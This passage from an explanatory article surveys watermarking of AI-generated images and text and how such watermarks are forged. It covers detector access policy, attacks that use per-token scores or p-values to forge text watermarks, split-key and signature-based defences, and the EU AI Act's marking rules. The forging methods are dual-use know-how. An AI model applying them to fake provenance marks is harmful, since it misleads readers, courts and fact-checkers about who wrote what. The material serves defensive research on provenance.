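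| Defence | Forgeries made by reprompting | Genuine watermarked images |
|---|---|---|
| SemBind | Accepted up to 46.2% | Has no forgery alert |
| G-Cos | Flagged 19.7–24.0% | Flagged 96.8–98.0% after blurring |
| L-SPD | Flagged at most 21.3% | Flagged at most 3.6% |
| PGID-F | Flagged 18.6–39.7% | Flagged 6.2% of unprocessed PRC images |
| Tripwire-WM | Accepted at most 1.8% | Accepted at least 99% |

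With imprinting, SemBind accepted up to 55.0% of the forgeries. Tripwire-WM accepted none and reported all of them.

The extra draft roughly doubles the time needed to release an image. The results also assume that the forger can't query the detector and doesn't know the network that describes the images. That network has to tolerate some differences between images, because the draft and the final image are different pictures made from the same prompt. A forger who keeps the scene and changes one detail, such as the words on a placard, might therefore go undetected. The comparison didn't test this, because its forgeries had entirely different content from the originals.

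A forged watermark can cause errors even in a detector that doesn't check for watermarks. Researchers reported in June 2026 that adding a watermark to a recording of a real voice can make a deepfake detector classify the recording as fake.

### Genuine marks on human work

None of these defences helps when people misunderstand a genuine mark. If a student asks a chatbot to proofread an essay and submits the corrected version unchanged, Cocktail would correctly classify the text as intact, but the student would still have written nearly all of it.

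Anthropic says only that Claude may have processed marked content. Processing includes summarizing content and converting files, where the ideas or data may come from someone else.

The wording of a detector's result matters for images too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported on October 21 that Google's SynthID detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied this, and Full Fact described the images as apparently real. Its finding is not evidence that anyone had forged a watermark. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

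A separate problem had emerged in July, when the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Gemini could confuse SynthID results within a single chat. In one test, Gemini missed the watermark in a marked video after checking an unmarked image (*Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat*, 2026). Several staff members reproduced the pattern with other files. Lead Stories suspected the fault came from building the detector into a chatbot, whereas OpenAI offers its detector as a standalone tool.

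## Choosing keys, signatures and access to the detector

A journalist who wants to know whether a text carries a company's watermark usually has to ask that company. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give two reasons why this may be unacceptable. Someone checking a summary of their medical records may not want to send it to the company. If a court is hearing a claim that the company's model produced harmful text, the company has an interest in the result. Publishing the key would solve both problems but also let anyone add the watermark to any text. The company can instead offer a tool that tests texts without revealing the key, but a forger can use the tool's results to guide a forgery.

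### Who can run a detector

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention forgery, but the European Commission's study of text marking treats resistance to forgery as part of reliability. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked them to offer a free interface or a public detector to users and other interested parties.

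Anthropic's detector for Claude's text is in private preview, and only eligible organisations can use it. This gives forgers fewer chances to practise, but most people who receive a suspicious text can't check it themselves. Google opened its SynthID detector for images and video to users worldwide in October 2026, so anyone can check a picture, including someone trying to forge the watermark.

### How much the answers help a forger

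The risk of forgery depends on what the detector returns. Milis and colleagues took 1,000 human-written answers, averaging about 220 tokens, and tried to make a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flag them as watermarked. They either replaced up to 10% of the words or had a small model rephrase the text. When the detector returned a score for every token, they could swap low-scoring words for high-scoring ones, or favor high-scoring tokens while rephrasing. The table shows the share of forgeries that the detector flagged.

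| What the detector returns | Gumbel-max, word edits | Gumbel-max, rephrasing | Green list, word edits | Green list, rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes or no | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| A score for each token | 56.3% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 78.6% |

Word edits were effective against Gumbel-max but barely worked against the green list, probably because the two schemes score tokens differently. Turning a red token green adds only one to the green-list count, while a well-chosen word under Gumbel-max can score several times the average.

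A forger can't tell from a yes-or-no answer whether an edit has moved the text closer to the threshold, because the answer changes only when the text crosses it. But a forger with unlimited queries could keep submitting new texts until the detector wrongly flags one as watermarked. That would take about 1,000 attempts on average at the false positive rate in these tests, and about 100 at the 1% rate that OpenAI's detector targets, so a public detector also needs a query limit. Milis and colleagues suggest that it could answer at random for texts close to the threshold.

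Some detectors might return a p-value, the probability that ordinary text would score at least as high. A p-value reveals nearly as much as token scores do. A forger can submit a text with and without a particular word, convert both p-values back into total scores, and subtract to estimate the word's score. This takes at least twice as many queries as getting token scores directly, so query limits would slow the forger down. A public tool that displayed a precise probability that a model wrote the text would help forgers in the same way.

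### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise based on TextSeal, Meta's version of Gumbel-max. TextSeal has two keys and picks one at random for each token, whereas the randomized key selection described earlier uses one key for a whole output. The provider can publish a detector for one key and keep the other secret.

In a genuine text, both keys leave equally strong signals on average. A forger guided by the public detector strengthens only the public signal, while the private one stays at the level of ordinary text. The provider can check for this imbalance by subtracting each token's private score from its public score. If nobody has used the public detector to alter the text, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that ten differences are all positive is then 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, just below the team's threshold of 1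 in 1,000.

The full test also uses the size of the differences. It adds the differences up, then randomly flips their signs 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is at least as high as the original. When Milis and colleagues ran it on 5,992 genuine texts, it wrongly flagged 0.17% of them as forged.

The balance test catches many forgeries, but far from all. When the forger used token scores from the public detector and edited 20% of the words, 99.3% of forgeries passed the public detector and 84.9% passed the full detector, which uses both keys. The balance test flagged 77.9% of those that passed the full detector, so 18.8% of all forgeries passed both the full detector and the balance test. Editing 40% of the words made the public signal so strong that the test caught essentially every forgery.

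A forger who knows about the test can stop earlier, when the public signal is strong enough to influence the full detector but not yet suspicious. The best version of this strategy got 44.7% of forgeries past both checks. It works only if the detector returns at least a p-value, so the provider's best protection is still to return only yes or no.

The balance test also can't detect forgeries made without the public detector. Piggyback spoofing weakens both signals equally, if it weakens them noticeably at all. A forger who infers the watermark rule from collected outputs learns both keys. In the team's tests, this inference attack succeeded on most texts when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three.

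Splitting the key weakens the public detector, because only half the tokens carry its signal. The public detector missed 9.0% of genuine texts averaging about 360 tokens, compared with 1.7% for the full detector. Given only the first 100 tokens, it caught 24.6%, while the full detector caught 57.7%.

It also leaves part of the trust problem unsolved. The public sees only the first result, which was positive for 99.3% of the forgeries with 20% of words edited. Only someone with the private key can show that the text is a forgery, and in a dispute that may be the accused company. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to regulators, investigators and other trusted partners, which would allow an independent check without publishing the private key.

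### Signatures that anyone can check

Digital signatures, which Bileve also uses, don't require a secret detector, because the public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one.

The scheme that Fairoze and colleagues first published in 2023 hides a signature in the text as follows:

1. The model writes a short block of text as usual.
2. The software signs the block, adds spare bits for error correction, and scrambles the result so that it looks random.
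3. The model drafts the next few words again and again until a public function maps them to the next one or two bits of the scrambled signature.
4. The software repeats the third step until the text contains all the bits.

About half of all drafts will match one required bit, and a quarter will match two. If the next words are so predictable that no draft fits, the software accepts the closest one and relies on the spare bits to correct the error. The detector, which needs neither the model nor a secret, applies the public function to the text, reconstructs the signature and checks it against the first block.

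Even in its most compact setting, the signature needed more than 1,000 tokens, whereas the statistical detectors described earlier can work with 200. Changing one word also scrambles the rest of the signature, because each bit depends on all the text since the signed block. The proof guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch about twice as long as the block and its signature survives.

This fragility stops simple piggyback spoofing, but the signature gives only limited protection against forgery. The proof guarantees only that any text that passes contains a stretch, at least as long as the signed block, that also appears in some genuine output. In the experiments, that block was 16 or 32 characters long. A forger could copy a signed block and have another model write a different continuation that encodes the same signature, since the function that maps words to bits is public. Signing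 a longer block would protect more of the text, but the forger could still rewrite the part that carries the signature.

### Making a signature survive editing

A signature can survive slight changes to the content only if it covers something that those changes leave the same. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) studied this idea for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*. A neural network reduces a picture to a list of numbers that should change little when someone crops or compresses the picture. The provider signs the list, then hides the list and signature in the picture with a robust watermark. The detector checks the signature and compares the hidden list with one it computes from the picture.

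The team proved that this design would be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable if all its components were secure, but current neural networks are not. Without an attack, SSCD, one of the best, rated a picture and its altered copy as more similar than two unrelated pictures 98.6% of the time. After an attacker changed each color value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, the figure fell to 5.7%, far worse than guessing. A forger could use such changes to give an unrelated picture nearly the same list as a signed one. Publishing the detector makes this easier because it gives everyone a copy of the network to test changes on.

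*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signature out of the content. The provider signs a 32-bit record and publishes it in a registry. The software turns the record into 96 yes-or-no questions, such as whether three particular bits add up to an odd number. Each token counts as a vote on one question, and the software favors tokens that vote for the correct answer. The detector takes the majority vote on each question and looks in the registry for a signed record that matches those answers.

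An edit removes or changes some votes without invalidating the signature. In tests with 30 prompts and outputs of 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted every unedited text. It also accepted at least 29 of the 30 texts after each of eight kinds of edit, including replacing 10% of the tokens. With outputs of 500 tokens, the lowest acceptance rate was 80%.

The detector also rejected all 90 control texts, which is hard to explain. Ordinary texts should match about half of a record's answers by chance, so a detector that required only a 50% match should have accepted many of them. It accepted none, even when Fu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 30%. Their proof that ordinary text will rarely pass applies only to thresholds above 50%.

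DHMark also doesn't yet solve the forgery problem. Its design calls for a component that lets outsiders check a token's vote without letting them choose tokens by their votes, as the provider can, but the prototype has only a placeholder for it. If anyone can calculate the votes, a forger can favor the same tokens as the provider and match an existing record. Fu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover a forger who optimizes text against the detector. A long enough passage copied from a genuine output also passes the detector, whatever text surrounds it.

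### A guarantee against people who have seen marked text

The usual guarantee for a watermark, called soundness, covers only people who act without knowledge of the keys. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) explain in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* that this excludes anyone who has seen marked text or tried the detector. Soundness therefore does not protect against a forger who studies outputs, and it may not even cover an honest writer who has read a chatbot's answers and thoroughly reworked them.

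Unforgeability is a stronger guarantee. The attacker can request as many outputs as an efficient program can handle, and can use the detector or its public key. Even so, the attacker must be unable to produce text that passes the detector and is far from every genuine output they have seen. When Lin and colleagues combine this with robustness, they get a condition that must hold in both directions, except with negligible probability:

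detector accepts the text ⇔ the text is close to an output the attacker has seen

Robustness requires the detector to accept every text close to a watermarked one, and unforgeability requires it to reject all distant texts. An ordinary signature can't meet both requirements because any change to the text invalidates it. Lin and colleagues introduce robust signatures, which stay valid for texts close to the signed one.

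They build these from a property-preserving hash, a function that reduces a text to a shorter string of bits that can still be used to test whether another text is close to the original. The provider computes the hash of a block of text and signs it with an ordinary signature. To check another version of the block, the detector verifies the signature and then uses the hash to test whether the two versions are close. A forger would have to either sign a new hash without the private key or find a distant text that the hash wrongly treats as close. The security of the two components prevents any efficient attacker from doing either, a guarantee that the neural networks in the image scheme did not offer.

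To watermark a long output, the software divides it into blocks of equal size and hides each block's robust signature in the next one. The detector looks for a long enough chain of blocks with valid signatures. No later block contains a signature for the last block in the chain, so the guarantee covers only the blocks before it. The guarantee also doesn't cover text outside the chain, which could be anything.

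In Lin and colleagues' construction, two blocks are "close" if they differ in few positions when the detector compares them bit by bit. This allows word substitutions if the new words take up the same number of bits. Inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the block usually no longer counts as close, even if a reader would hardly notice the change. A full paraphrase is even further outside the limit. Lin and colleagues think signatures that tolerate insertions and deletions are within reach, but they haven't built them.

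The version with a public detector also tolerates fewer changes, because the share of errors it permits shrinks as the blocks grow, while the share permitted with a secret detector stays constant. Both versions need text with enough unpredictable word choices to hold the signatures, so short answers and much computer code may be unsuitable. The paper gives proofs but no working system, and no measurements of how long a text would have to be in practice.

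The same method could in principle replace the neural network in the image scheme. But the available hashes would compare pixel values or similar numbers, and Lin and colleagues warn that these constructions may not be practical.

### Recovering the original wording

Even a perfect implementation would accept some texts whose meaning a forger has reversed. Suppose a model writes "The audit found no evidence of fraud" in a long report, and a forger replaces "no" with "clear". The altered report differs from the original by one word, so the detector must accept it. The guarantee still holds because it rules out only texts that are far from every output the forger has seen. A stricter limit on changes would also reject harmless corrections and could still allow a one-word change like this one.

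Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure of closeness is likely to settle every question of attribution, so they let the detector recover the original text. The detector uses the hash in the signature and the altered block to work out exactly which bits changed, then reverses those changes to restore the block as the model wrote it. In the audit example, the detector would return the sentence with "no" in place of "clear", and a reader could see that the model had reported the opposite.

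Cocktail can detect that someone has tampered with a text, but it doesn't show the earlier wording. Recovery shows that wording without needing the model, the original prompt or a store of the model's past outputs, and it reveals only passages close to the one being checked. Lin and colleagues also prove that an efficient attacker can't make the detector return an invented original, so every passage it recovers comes from a genuine output that the attacker approximately copied.

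A person still has to decide what the differences mean. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a teacher recovers the AI-generated passage that a student copied with some changes, then judges whether the student's use of AI was permitted.
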